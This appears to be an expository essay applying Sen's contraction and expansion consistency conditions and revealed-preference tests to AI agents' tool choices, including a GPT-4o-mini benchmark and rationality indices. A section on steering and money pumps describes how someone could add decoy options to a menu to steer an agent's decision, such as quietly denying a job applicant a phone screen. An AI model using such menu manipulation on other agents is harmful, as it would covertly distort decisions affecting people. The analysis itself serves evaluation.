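# Sen's contraction and expansion consistency applied to AI systems with changing options

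## Choice from changing menus and Sen's two conditions

Contraction consistency and expansion consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen labelled alpha and beta, are conditions on how choices from different sets of options fit together. A single ranking of the options accounts for everything a chooser chooses if and only if the chooser satisfies both conditions across all possible sets. Economists have long used such conditions to study consumers and committees. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or a database query. The conditions apply equally to agents, because the tools an agent can call often change from one moment to the next.

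Suppose someone asks a company's support assistant twice how many orders shipped in March. The first time, the assistant can use a web search, a database query or a code runner, and it picks the database query. An administrator then switches off the code runner. The second time, the assistant picks the web search, even though the database query is still available. This is a menu reversal, in which adding or removing a third option switches the choice between two options that remain available.

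A faulty tool selector could behave this way, but so could a sensible one if the disappearance of the code runner was evidence that the company's internal systems were down and the database out of date. The assistant may also be balancing two objectives, such as accuracy and low cost, and that balance may shift as tools come and go. The two picks alone do not show which explanation is correct, but they do rule out the possibility that the assistant was following a fixed ranking of its tools with no ties.

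### Menus and choice functions

A menu is the set of options available to the system at one decision. When the system chooses a tool, the menu is the list of functions that the developer's software sends with the request, plus, usually, the option of answering without a tool. When it chooses a plan, the menu is every sequence of steps it could carry out with its current tools, so this menu shrinks much faster than the tool list when tools are removed. Three tools allow twelve plans of one or two steps, and removing one tool leaves six. When it chooses a response, the menu is a batch of candidate answers to one prompt, such as eight drafts from which a scoring model returns the best. Fresh sampling produces a different batch each time.

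Tyson (2005) specifies in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* that the alternatives on a menu are mutually exclusive. An AI assistant may well search the web and then query the database, so either its tool menu must describe a single decision about which tool to call next, or the options must be whole plans.

A choice function C assigns to each nonempty finite menu A a nonempty set C(A) of options from A. This set may contain several options even if the agent will use only one. Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence*, read C(A) as everything the chooser deems selectable, with the final pick left to a later step such as a coin flip. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, read it as the options the chooser would pick under further circumstances that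 the model leaves out. On either reading, the definition covers a tool selector that marks the acceptable tools and then calls the one with the shortest queue.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

Contraction consistency (alpha) holds when every option the system chooses from a menu is also among its choices from any subset of that menu that contains the option. Formally, if B ⊆ A and x is in both C(A) and B, then x is in C(B).

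Expansion consistency (beta) concerns options that the system chooses together. If x and y are both in C(B), and B ⊆ A, then C(A) contains either both of them or neither.

Sen used a second expansion condition, gamma, which requires that an option the system chooses from each of two menus also be among its choices from their union. Formally, if x is in C(A) and C(B), then x is in C(A ∪ B).

Four invented agents show that an agent can satisfy one condition without satisfying the other. Each has the same three tools: a web search (s), a database query (d) and a code runner (r).

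| Menu | Ranking agent | Switching agent | Margin agent | Trimming agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s, d} | d | s | s, d | s, d |
| {s, r} | s, r | r | r | s, r |
| {d, r} | d | d | d, r | d, r |
| {s, d, r} | d | d | d, r | d, r |
| Alpha | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Beta | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Gamma | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The ranking agent puts the database query first and treats search and the code runner as equally good. It chooses the query from the full menu and from both pairs that contain it, as alpha requires. It chooses both search and the code runner when they are the only options and neither when the query is added, so beta holds. Gamma holds too, since the agent chooses the query from both of its pairs and from their union, which is the full menu.

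The switching agent is the support assistant with its remaining choices filled in. It picks the query from the full menu but not from {s, d}, so it violates alpha. It satisfies beta and gamma only trivially, because it never chooses two tools together, which beta requires for a test, and no tool wins two different pairs, which gamma requires.

For the margin agent, suppose search answers 80% of such questions correctly, the database query 85% and the code runner 90%. The agent rejects a tool only when another tool on the menu is at least seven points more accurate. When the menu contains only search and the query, both are acceptable. When the code runner is added, the agent rejects search, which is ten points less accurate than the code runner, but keeps the query, which is only five points less accurate. This breaks beta, but it is hardly a fault, because small differences in measured accuracy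 are often noise and an engineer might write this rule on purpose.

The trimming agent accepts both tools on any menu of two but discards the slowest tool, search, from a menu of three. It therefore chooses search from {s, d} and from {s, r} but not from their union, so it violates gamma, and it also violates beta.

### From the conditions to a ranking

Suppose an observer knows C(A) for every finite menu. The choices are rationalizable if there is one fixed preference relation such that C(A) always consists of the best options in A, where an option is best if the chooser strictly prefers nothing else in A to it. Two equivalences then hold:

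- Alpha and gamma together are equivalent to the existence of some such relation. It compares every pair of options and contains no cycle of strict preference, but it may be intransitive.
- Alpha and beta together are equivalent to a stable ranking, meaning a relation that is complete (it compares any two options, possibly as equals) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z), and that stays the same on every menu.

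One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a fixed relation determines the choices, so that an option is chosen from a menu when nothing there beats it. If nothing in a menu beats x, then nothing in a smaller menu drawn from it beats x either, which gives alpha. If nothing in A beats x and nothing in B does, then nothing in their union does, which gives gamma. If the relation is also a ranking, two options that both come top of the same menu must be tied, so when that menu is enlarged, either both are chosen or neither is, which gives beta.

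For the other direction, we assume alpha and gamma and call x at least as good as y when x is in C({x, y}). If x is in C(A), then by alpha x is in C({x, y}) for every other y in A, so x is at least as good as everything in A. Conversely, if x is at least as good as everything in A, then x is in C({x, y}) for each y in A. The union of these pairs is A, so applying gamma repeatedly gives x in C(A). Strict preference cannot contain a cycle, because a menu of the options in the cycle would have no best member, and a choice function always returns at least one option. In *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Dong (2022) derive the same theorem as a corollary of a more general one.

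Now assume alpha and beta instead. Let x be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. The choice set of the menu {x, y, z} contains at least one option.

1. If it contains z, then by alpha z is in C({y, z}). So is y, by assumption. By beta, y must then be in C({x, y, z}) as well.
2. If it contains y, the same argument on the pair {x, y} shows that x is in C({x, y, z}).
3. So x is in C({x, y, z}) in every case, and by alpha x is in C({x, z}). The relation is transitive.

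We still need to show that if nothing in A beats an option x in A, then x is in C(A). For any w in C(A), alpha implies that w is in C({x, w}). The option x is also in C({x, w}) because w does not beat it, so beta implies that x is in C(A).

The ranking agent and the margin agent illustrate the difference between the two equivalences. The margin agent chooses by a fixed relation in which the code runner beats search and the query ties with both, so its ties are not transitive. This relation belongs to a class, due to Thomas Schwartz and described by Brandt and Dong, in which each option has a utility and the chooser registers an improvement only when it exceeds a threshold. Alpha and gamma also allow stranger relations, such as that of an agent that strictly prefers the query to search and search to the code runner, yet treats the query and the code runner as equals, though few people would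 say that such an agent ranks its tools.

If an agent satisfies alpha and gamma, its choices from pairs of options determine its choices from all larger menus, which is useful to anyone deploying it. Kenneth Arrow made this observation about the classical theory, and Tyson repeats it. Twenty tools form 1,048,575 nonempty menus but only 190 pairs, so 190 observations are enough to predict such an agent's choice from any menu of those tools. However, confirming that the agent satisfies the two conditions requires observing its choices from larger menus.

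The assumption that the record covers every menu matters. Cantone and colleagues give the smallest example, in which a chooser picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and nobody has seen it choose from all three. The observed choices don't contradict alpha, beta or gamma, but no completion of the record is rationalizable, because the menu of three would have no best option. Real logs have many such gaps, which is why software for logged choices, such as the package documented in PrefGraph's *Abstract Choice Theory and Menu-Based Analysis*, searches for cycles of any length.

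Alpha is the oldest of the conditions. John Nash used a precursor of it in his 1950 paper on bargaining. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, reconstruct his reasoning: two parties who can agree on x out of a large set should find it easier to agree on x out of a smaller one, because x has fewer rivals. Tyson traces the condition in its general form to Herman Chernoff's "Rational Selection of Decision Functions" (1954). Arrow's "Rational Choice Functions and Orderings" (1959) moved the theory from consumers' budgets to arbitrary finite menus and connected consistent choice with a complete and transitive ordering. Sen's 1971 paper supplied the result for alpha and gamma. It also linked alpha and beta to the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson had introduced for consumers in 1938 and which is equivalent to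 the two together.

A chooser can also satisfy expansion consistency while violating alpha. Tyson's paper studies such choosers, including one who notices fewer differences between options as the menu gets longer. In Tyson's example, four options have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. From the full menu, the chooser accepts the top three, having noticed only that the worst one is bad. When the worst option is removed, the menu is short enough for the chooser to notice the remaining differences, and it accepts only the best. This violates alpha, because the option with utility 1 is acceptable on the menu of four but not on the menu of three. The chooser's preferences are the same for both menus, so a failure of alpha can come from how well a chooser perceives the menu, even when nothing is wrong with its preferences.

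Choices can pass all the conditions and still be bad, because the conditions concern only the form of a set of choices. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear measure of their own happiness and always acts to minimise it. These choices are perfectly rationalizable by a ranking that reverses the person's real preferences. A tool selector that always called the tool least likely to work would likewise pass alpha, beta and gamma. In another of their examples, a decision maker ignores the contents of two candidates' files and takes whichever is on top of an alphabetical pile. Similarly, an agent that always called the first tool on an alphabetical list would produce a stable ranking of names, but a developer could learn nothing from it about the tools' usefulness. Rubinstein and Salant add that rationalizability would be a purely procedural property if one treated the decision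 maker as a robot turning menus into picks. Sen came to doubt even that, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking to objectives, values or norms outside them.

### Systems that return exactly one option

Most deployed agents call a single tool rather than report a set of acceptable ones. Let c(A) be the option such a system returns from menu A. Alpha then simplifies to the condition that if B is a subset of A that still contains c(A), then c(B) = c(A). If the system's choice from every finite menu is known, this condition alone implies a strict ranking of the options, and the proof takes only a few lines.

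Let x rank above y when c({x, y}) = x. The system returns exactly one option from each pair, so exactly one of the two ranks above the other. To show that this order is transitive, suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z. If c({x, y, z}) were z, alpha would require c({y, z}) = z, which contradicts y ranking above z. If it were y, alpha would require c({x, y}) = y, which contradicts x ranking above y. So c({x, y, z}) = x, and by alpha c({x, z}) = x, which means x ranks above z. For any menu A, alpha also implies that c(A) ranks above every other option in A, so the system always returns the top-ranked option on the menu.

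This result depends on menus being finite. Peters and Wakker study single choices from convex regions of possible outcomes, as in bargaining over continuous quantities, so two isolated points never form a menu by themselves. Alpha still guarantees that a relation underlies the choices, but that relation can be cyclic, and they construct a two-dimensional example with a cycle of length four. Tool lists and batches of responses are finite, so agents that choose from them avoid this problem.

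Rubinstein and Salant point out that, for single choices, the order in which a chooser makes its decisions matters when alpha fails. When the support assistant chooses among all three tools at once, it picks the database query. If it is offered the code runner first, declines it, and then chooses between the other two, it picks the web search. A developer who splits one tool-selection step into two, perhaps to shorten the prompt, would change the assistant's behaviour without changing the tools.

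A system that returns one option from each menu satisfies beta trivially, because beta applies only when a system chooses two options from the same menu. Some of the literature uses a stronger condition, Georges Bordes's beta-plus, which says that if any option from the smaller menu B is among the choices from the larger menu A, then everything in C(B) is too. Tyson shows that for single choices, beta-plus is equivalent to alpha. When alpha holds, beta and beta-plus coincide, so the equivalence theorem is the same with either. The switching agent, which fails alpha, passes beta and fails beta-plus.

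An evaluator therefore needs more than an agent's final picks to test it for beta. The evaluator could ask the agent to name every tool it would accept, check the scores a selector assigns for ties, or run the same request many times and work with the choice probabilities. All three methods have problems. The tools a model lists as acceptable may not match the tools it would actually call. Exact ties between scores are rare, so in practice the evaluator counts two scores as tied if they lie within some tolerance, and the tolerance alone can produce failures of beta. With scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and a tolerance of 0.07, a selector with a stable ranking looks just like the margin agent.

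Ties also make single picks harder to judge. If the support assistant ranks the web search and the database query equally and breaks ties at random, it can pick each once without being inconsistent. The proof above assumes that a given menu always yields the same option, which may not be true of a language model that samples its output.

### Three conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

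"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" has at least three meanings in this literature. Peters and Wakker, like Rubinstein and Salant, use it for alpha applied to single choices, a condition that compares what one chooser picks from two menus.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's condition requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same on every menu. Suppose an assistant picks the database query 60% of the time, the web search 30% and the code runner 10%. If someone removes the code runner, the query must still be twice as likely as the search, so their probabilities become about 67% and 33%. An assistant that obeys this condition will still, one time in five, pick the query from the full menu and then the search from the shorter one. Those two picks violate alpha if each is treated as the assistant's single fixed choice from that menu.

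Arrow's condition applies to group decisions and compares two states of opinion, not two menus. If every person's preference between x and y is the same in both states, the group's preference between x and y must be too, however much people have changed their minds about other options. Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow, who illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) observes that this example does not fit the condition, because the voters' preferences are naturally understood as unchanged and only the list of candidates has shrunk. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, suggested "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name, and credited Paramesh Ray with clarifying how Arrow's condition relates to Luce's and others.

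A system can satisfy alpha and still violate Arrow's condition. Suppose two users rank three candidate responses, and the system gives each response two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last (the Borda count). The first user ranks them x, z, y and the second ranks them y, x, z, so the totals are 3 for x, 2 for y and 1 for z. If the system computes these totals once and then always returns the highest-scoring response available, it follows a stable ranking and satisfies alpha on every menu. But if both users change their minds only about z, the first might rank the responses x, y, z and the second y, z, x. The totals would then be 2 for x and 3 for y. The group's preference between x and y would flip even though neither user's had changed, which violates Arrow's condition.

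Majority voting on pairs, by contrast, satisfies Arrow's condition, because the result for x and y depends only on how people compare those two, but it can violate alpha. If three users rank the responses x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. When a system that follows the majority on every pair must choose from all three, whichever response it chooses would lose to one of the others if only those two were offered, which violates alpha.

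## Testing recorded choices for one stable ranking

The theorems so far require knowing what the system chooses from every menu. A developer usually has only a log, in which a few menus appear many times and most never appear. Economists have a test that works on such incomplete records, using only the menu and the option the system picked at each decision.

### From a log to a graph

The developer lists every call with its menu and pick, then draws an arrow from the picked option to each option the system passed over. If the support assistant picks the database query when it could also have used the web search or the code runner, the developer draws arrows from the query to the other two. The developer then checks the graph for a cycle, a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. The log fits a strict ranking if and only if the graph has no cycle.

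If the system follows a strict ranking, every arrow points down the ranking, so no path can return to its start. Conversely, if a graph with finitely many options has no cycle, at least one option has no arrow pointing to it. Putting that option first, deleting it along with its arrows, and repeating with what remains produces an order in which every picked option ranks above the options it beat. If the log never connects two options, several orders may fit, and PrefGraph's software returns one of them.

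The strong axiom of revealed preference requires that the graph have no cycles of any length. The weak axiom rules out only cycles of two arrows, where the system picks x over y on one menu and y over x on another.

Alpha is weaker than either axiom on an incomplete log, because it applies only when one menu is a subset of another. Suppose the assistant picks the web search from {search, query, code runner} and the database query from {search, query, email}. No strict ranking can put search above query and also query above search, and the two choices violate the weak axiom. They don't violate alpha, because neither menu contains the other.

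The weak axiom, like alpha, misses the cycle of three pairs described earlier when the log contains no choice from all three options. The strong axiom detects it, as PrefGraph's *Tutorial 2* shows on a similar log.

Alpha alone guarantees a strict ranking when the log covers every pair and every triple of options and the system returns one option each time. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) uses this result, which comes from Sen (1971). The earlier proof for single picks built the ranking from these same menus. For twenty tools, covering every pair and triple takes 1,330 menus. Bossert and Suzumura (2005) explain in *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* that the weak and strong axioms are equivalent only when the collection of menus is rich enough. They credit Marcel Richter with a crucial step towards a theory that works for any collection.

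### Ties and Richter's congruence condition

Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, dealt with choosers that may accept several options from one menu. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, formally state the condition, called congruence. An arrow runs from x to y whenever the chooser accepts x from a menu that contains y, even if it also accepts y. Congruence requires that if a path of arrows leads from x to y, and the chooser accepts y from a menu that contains x, then it also accepts x from that menu. On any collection of menus, congruence holds if and only if the accepted options are always the best ones under a single stable ranking, with ties allowed.

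The margin agent, which rejects a tool only when another is at least seven points more accurate, fails congruence even if the log contains only two-tool menus. It accepts both tools when offered search and the query, and both when offered the query and the code runner. These choices rank search at least as high as the query, and the query at least as high as the code runner. Congruence therefore requires the agent to accept search alongside the code runner, but it accepts only the code runner. A test of beta would need a larger menu to detect this failure.

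Most logs record one pick per menu and no ties. Nishimura and colleagues point out that such data alone cannot rule out a stable ranking, because the chooser might be indifferent among all the options. The arrow test for single picks works only because it assumes that the system strictly prefers each pick to everything it passed over. In consumer theory, the economist Sydney Afriat instead assumed that more of a good is better. A developer could make a similar assumption where one tool is plainly worse than another, such as the same search at a higher price. If an agent picks the more expensive search, indifference cannot explain the choice.

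### Measuring how far a log fails

A single mistaken choice can create a cycle, and Dean (2015) warns in *Testing for Rationality* that real data almost always fail the test. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a log fails and how badly.

The Houtman-Maks index is the share of observations in the largest part of the log that contains no cycle. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) describes the same calculation as a search for the fewest outliers whose removal leaves every remaining choice optimal. Consider a log of 100 calls, adapted from an example by Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*:

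| Menu | Pick | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| {search, query} | search | 48 |
| {query, code runner} | query | 48 |
| {search, query, code runner} | query | 2 |
| {search, code runner} | code runner | 2 |

The 96 calls in the first two rows fit a ranking with search first, query second and code runner third. The other four calls do not fit it. Any other ranking would fail to fit at least 48 calls, so the index is 0.96.

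Finding the largest consistent part of a choice log can take a lot of computation. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, give the example of a log of 50 choices, at most 41 of which are consistent with one another. Checking subsets one by one, from the largest down, would take more than 655 million checks. They recast the task as a standard covering problem, which is to find the smallest set of observations whose removal breaks every cycle. Off-the-shelf software then computed exact scores for six experimental subjects in less than a quarter of a second each. Earlier researchers had been unable to compute these scores.

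The index ignores how bad each inconsistent choice was. Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index takes this into account. For a candidate ranking, it counts how many available options rank above the one the chooser picked, averages this count over the log, and then selects the ranking with the lowest average. Formally, if f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the chooser picks a from menu A, the index is the minimum, over all strict rankings P, of

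Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a).

In each of the four stray calls in the log above, the system passes over one better option, so the swaps index is 4/100, or 0.04. If it had chosen the code runner in the two stray calls where all three tools were available, it would have passed over two better options each time. The swaps index would rise to 0.06, while the Houtman-Maks index would stay at 0.96.

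Weighting by severity can produce odd comparisons. A chooser that deviates by three places on 5% of decisions scores 0.15, which is worse than the 0.10 for one that deviates by one place on 10% of decisions. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) constructs a case in which the index gives a better score to a chooser that acts rationally with probability 0.90 than to one with probability 0.95, even though the index recovers the right ranking for both. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) adds the objection that the index ignores indifference, which may be the real reason choices vary. An assistant that tosses a coin between two equally good tools scores 0.5 on that menu. The Houtman-Maks index does no better, since it would discard half the calls.

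### GPT-4o-mini on five workplace tasks

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* tests GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, against the strong axiom. The benchmark has five workplace tasks, each with five actions. For each task, GPT-4o-mini itself wrote ten cases, such as a support ticket or a job application. PrefGraph combined each case with five system prompts: a bare instruction, a decision tree, a preference for escalation, a preference for automation, and numbered reasoning. This gives 50 configurations per task and 250 in all. In each configuration, the model saw the same case with 15 menus, which covered all ten pairs of actions and five of the ten triples.

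PrefGraph ran every menu once at temperature 0, the setting at which the model returns its most probable answer (3,750 calls). It also ran each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7, which lets answers vary (75,000 calls). A configuration passed at temperature 0 if its choices satisfied the strong axiom, and at temperature 0.7 if a random utility model could explain its choice frequencies. The last column below shows PrefGraph's pass rates averaged over the five prompts.

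| Task | Actions | Pass rate, temperature 0 | Menu reversals | Pass rate, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | automatic reply, bug ticket, billing, account manager, escalate to vice-president | 88% | 3 | 54% |
| System alerts | auto-resolve, low-priority ticket, page on-call engineer, incident channel, runbook | 92% | 2 | 74% |
| Content moderation | approve, warn, hide, remove with strike, suspend and involve legal | 82% | 9 | 60% |
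| Job applications | reject, hold, phone screen, technical interview, fast-track | 74% | 15 | 62% |
| Procurement | auto-approve, tag, request quotes, escalate, deny | 84% | 8 | 61% (partial data) |

One job applicant had five years of Python experience at a mid-sized financial technology firm and no computer science degree. With the decision-tree prompt, the model chose a phone screen over putting the application on hold. When PrefGraph added automatic rejection to the menu, the model chose hold. The first choice ranks phone screen above hold and the second ranks hold above phone screen, so no single ranking fits both and this configuration fails. If the other 13 choices fit a ranking with phone screen just above hold, the configuration's Houtman-Maks index is 14/15, or about 0.93, and its swaps index is 1/15. PrefGraph attributes most reversals in this task to a compromise effect, which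 is a tendency to favour the middle options on a menu.

Reversals were fairly rare, although PrefGraph calls them frequent in the job task. Each task had 250 triples, five for each of 50 configurations, so 15 reversals affect at most 6% of them. Some failures also seem to have involved no reversal, because six support configurations failed the strong axiom but the task produced only three reversals. If the records are complete, at least three of those configurations contain a cycle among pairs whose triple PrefGraph did not show to the model. A check that only compared pairs with triples would have missed these cycles.

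Prompt wording made little difference on average, with pass rates at temperature 0 ranging from 80% for the bare instruction to 88% for the prompt that favours automation. Individual results varied more. The decision tree reached 100% on procurement but only 60% on job applications, where it produced six of the 15 reversals. Each of those two pass rates is based on ten cases, so one case changes it by ten percentage points.

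In content moderation, the model was less consistent on clear cases (60%) than on ambiguous or adversarial ones (100%), and under repeated sampling only 13% of configurations with clear cases passed. The 60% and 13% rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests they come from only three clear cases under five prompts. In some severe cases, the model failed because it refused every mild action, which PrefGraph interprets as a hard constraint rather than an inconsistency.

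Pass rates fell under repeated sampling in every task, with the smallest drop for job applications (12 points) and the largest for support tickets (34 points). The two columns come from different tests, so the drop does not measure the effect of temperature alone. PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency* explains that the strong axiom is unsuitable at temperature 0.7 because a model with a stable 80/20 preference between two options would violate it by sometimes picking the less preferred one. PrefGraph still concludes that the inconsistency is structural, because only 8 to 12% of menus produced mixed answers over 20 repetitions. That evidence is reasonable but incomplete, since a typical configuration still has one or two mixed menus, and 20 draws estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

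### What a random chooser would score

A pass rate means little unless we know how easy the test is to pass. In Dean's extreme example, two menus have no option in common, so every pattern of choice is consistent. A common benchmark is the pass rate of a chooser that picks uniformly at random from each menu.

In the PrefGraph design, each of the ten pairs allows two picks and each of the five triples allows three, so there are 2¹⁰ × 3⁵ = 248,832 possible patterns of choice. A strict ranking of the five actions determines all 15 picks, and different rankings give different patterns because they disagree on at least one pair. Since there are 5! = 120 rankings, only 120 patterns match a strict ranking and pass the test. A random chooser therefore passes with probability 120/248,832, or about 0.05%. Without the triples, 120 of 1,024 patterns would pass, or nearly 12%.

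GPT-4o-mini's pass rates of 74 to 92% are therefore far above chance, but random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A chooser that follows a ranking but slips independently on 2% of menus would complete 15 menus without a slip 74% of the time, since 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74. A slip rate of about 0.6% would give 92%. The pass rates are what one would expect from a mostly stable ranking with occasional departures, and they would fall if the test used more menus.

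The power calculation assumes that all 15 choices are present, but PrefGraph's timing results list only 150 of the 250 configurations as having sufficient data, defined as at least five logged menus. With so few menus, the test can have very little power. If the five menus were pairs arranged in a ring, with each action compared only with its two neighbours, a random chooser would pass 15 times out of 16.

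PrefGraph also acknowledges that its cases are synthetic, its menus contain at most three actions, and it has no human baseline. All the results come from one old model. Four other small open models did much worse on film recommendations. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* reports alpha violations of 37 to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, but transitivity violations of only 5 to 13%. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found good transitivity results for ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3, but the gap between alpha and transitivity violations means that such results give little assurance about menus that change.

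### Consistency as a training signal

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes using such tests in training as well as evaluation. Andrews starts from representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective explains it. A developer can generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and compute how far they violate the axioms. The developer needs neither known correct answers nor human ratings. Because the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary, a model that passes meets every requirement that this standard of rationality places on those answers.

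Andrews works out three cases:

- For stated probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model.
- For purchases from a budget, it is based on how much one must shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear.
- For investments under uncertainty, the penalty relaxes the comparisons between payoffs until a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain the choices.

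Each penalty changes smoothly enough with the model's answers to be useful in training, whereas a pass or fail result doesn't show which small change would help. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, since the same model may answer differently as a cautious investor than as a bold one. Differences caused by paraphrasing a question would count as violations.

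None of the three cases covers finite menus of tools. The swaps index could be used for these menus because it varies continuously with choice probabilities, though an agent would also score worse for randomising between equally good tools.

Andrews's main caveat is that a coherent model may have terrible beliefs and goals. He cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. He notes that this finding remains contested because later stress tests found substantial incoherence. In PrefGraph's procurement task, all 120 rankings of the five actions would incur zero penalty, including the one under which a model denies every request it can. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) likewise recommends treating revealed preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system,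 not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

A penalty on menu dependence could also remove behaviour that a developer wants. If the code runner's disappearance is evidence that the database is out of date, the support assistant should switch to the web search. Training on the strong axiom would discourage that switch unless the developer first separated out the cases where the menu carries information. The axioms are therefore safer to use in evaluation, where a person can examine each violation, than as an automatic penalty.

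### Steering and money pumps

An agent that violates alpha lets whoever writes the menu partly control its choices. Suppose the agent picks x from a large menu but y from a smaller one that also includes x. Someone who prefers x can get it by adding the extra options, even though the agent picks none of them. In PrefGraph's hiring example, someone who wanted to deny the applicant a phone screen could add automatic rejection to the list. The agent would then put the application on hold, and the record of outcomes would show no rejection that might raise suspicion.

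This kind of steering is impossible if an agent satisfies alpha and returns one option per menu, because whatever it picks from the larger menu is either a new option or the one it picked before. To steer an agent that violates alpha, someone must know which addition works. A random addition would rarely have steered GPT-4o-mini, but anyone with access to the same model could test many additions in private before using one. A supplier that can register tools with an agent might find a decoy this way and add it to get more calls for its real product.

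A money pump is a more demanding form of exploitation, in which an agent pays for a series of trades and ends up with what it had at the start. According to Bossert and Suzumura, an agent that accepts any trade for something at least as good as what it holds is open to a money pump exactly when its preferences contain a cycle with at least one strict preference. For example, an agent that strictly prefers search to the query, the query to the code runner, and the code runner to search would pay a small fee for each swap and return to its original tool after paying three fees. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who built money pumps that exploit intransitive preferences in language models.

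A cycle in a log does not prove that this is possible. If the agent is indifferent among the three tools and its picks only broke ties, it will swap them but will not pay to do so. Many decisions also involve no trade. The hiring agent does not own a phone screen it could sell, and it may not be able to reopen a decision once it has been carried out.

The hiring reversal also doesn't involve a cycle among pairs. To extract money from the agent, someone would have to let it pay to move from hold to phone screen, then add automatic rejection and charge it to move back to hold, then remove automatic rejection and start again. The agent would have to value each move enough to pay for it and respond to every offer without considering the earlier ones, whereas steering its choice requires only one change to one menu.

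Satisfying alpha does not guarantee protection from a money pump either. The margin agent's intransitive ties are enough to create one. Under Bossert and Suzumura's assumption about trades, the agent would swap the code runner for the query, swap the query for search, and then pay to get the code runner back. A developer who wanted to use its threshold rule for trading could block the pump by having the agent refuse swaps between options it rates as equally acceptable.

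## Testing choices that vary from run to run

A language model usually samples its answer, so the support assistant may pick the web search on one call and the database query on the next, even when the menu is the same. A developer can therefore describe the assistant by p(x, A), the probability that it picks option x from menu A. The developer can estimate this probability by sending the same request many times, or compute it from the scores the model assigns to possible next words if those are accessible.

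Two conflicting picks may be due to chance alone, so economists and psychologists replace alpha with conditions on the probability of each choice. From weakest to strongest, the three main conditions are regularity, the random utility model, and Luce's ratio condition.

### Regularity

Regularity holds when adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that the assistant picks an option that was already there. Formally, if x is in A and A ⊆ B, then p(x, A) ≥ p(x, B), where p(x, A) is the probability of picking x from A. When every probability is 0 or 1, this is alpha for single picks, because if the assistant always picks x from B and x is in A, it must also always pick x from A.

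The best-known violation is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one product draws buyers towards the better version. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) traces the effect to experiments by Huber and colleagues in 1982. An assistant would show this effect if it picked the database query half the time when the only alternative was search, but 60% of the time once someone added a slower copy of the query.

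In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Caliari and Petri (2025) study a chooser that first selects the acceptable options and then picks one at random, in proportion to fixed weights. They prove that such a chooser satisfies regularity for every possible set of weights if and only if its acceptable sets satisfy both alpha and beta. Alpha alone is therefore not enough, although economists often call regularity its probabilistic counterpart. Suppose the margin agent, which satisfies alpha but not beta, works this way, with a weight of 4 for search and 1 each for the query and the code runner. When only search and the query are available, both are acceptable and the agent picks the query 20% of the time. When the code runner is added, the agent rejects search, and the query's probability rises to 50%, which violates regularity.

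Some violations of regularity are sensible. An agent might route each payment through one of several processors. Processor A is cheap but sometimes goes down, and processor C is reliable but expensive. With only these two available, the agent sends everything to C to avoid having all its payments depend on A. If a second cheap processor, B, becomes available and its outages are unrelated to A's, the agent can split payments evenly between A and B. Adding B has then raised the probability of choosing A from 0 to 50%. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio et al., 2019) shows that choosers who randomise on purpose to hedge necessarily violate regularity, because they value options that complement each other.

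### The random utility model

A random utility model describes each run as if it drew a strict ranking from a fixed probability distribution and chose the highest-ranked option on the menu. So p(x, A) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in A. Regularity follows because any ranking that places x first on a menu also places x first on every smaller menu made by removing other options.

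The reverse does not hold. Suppose an assistant has four tools: search, the query, the code runner and email. It picks uniformly at random from every menu of two or three tools, but from the full menu it picks search 10% of the time and each of the others 30%. No tool's probability ever rises when the menu grows, so regularity holds. Yet no distribution over rankings fits these numbers:

1. Search beats the query in half of the rankings, by probability.
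2. Search beats both the query and the code runner in a third of them, and both the query and email in another third. These two groups may overlap.
3. Both groups lie within the half in which search beats the query, so they must overlap by at least 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.
4. In the overlap, search beats all three other tools. The assistant should therefore pick search from the full menu at least 16.7% of the time, not 10%.

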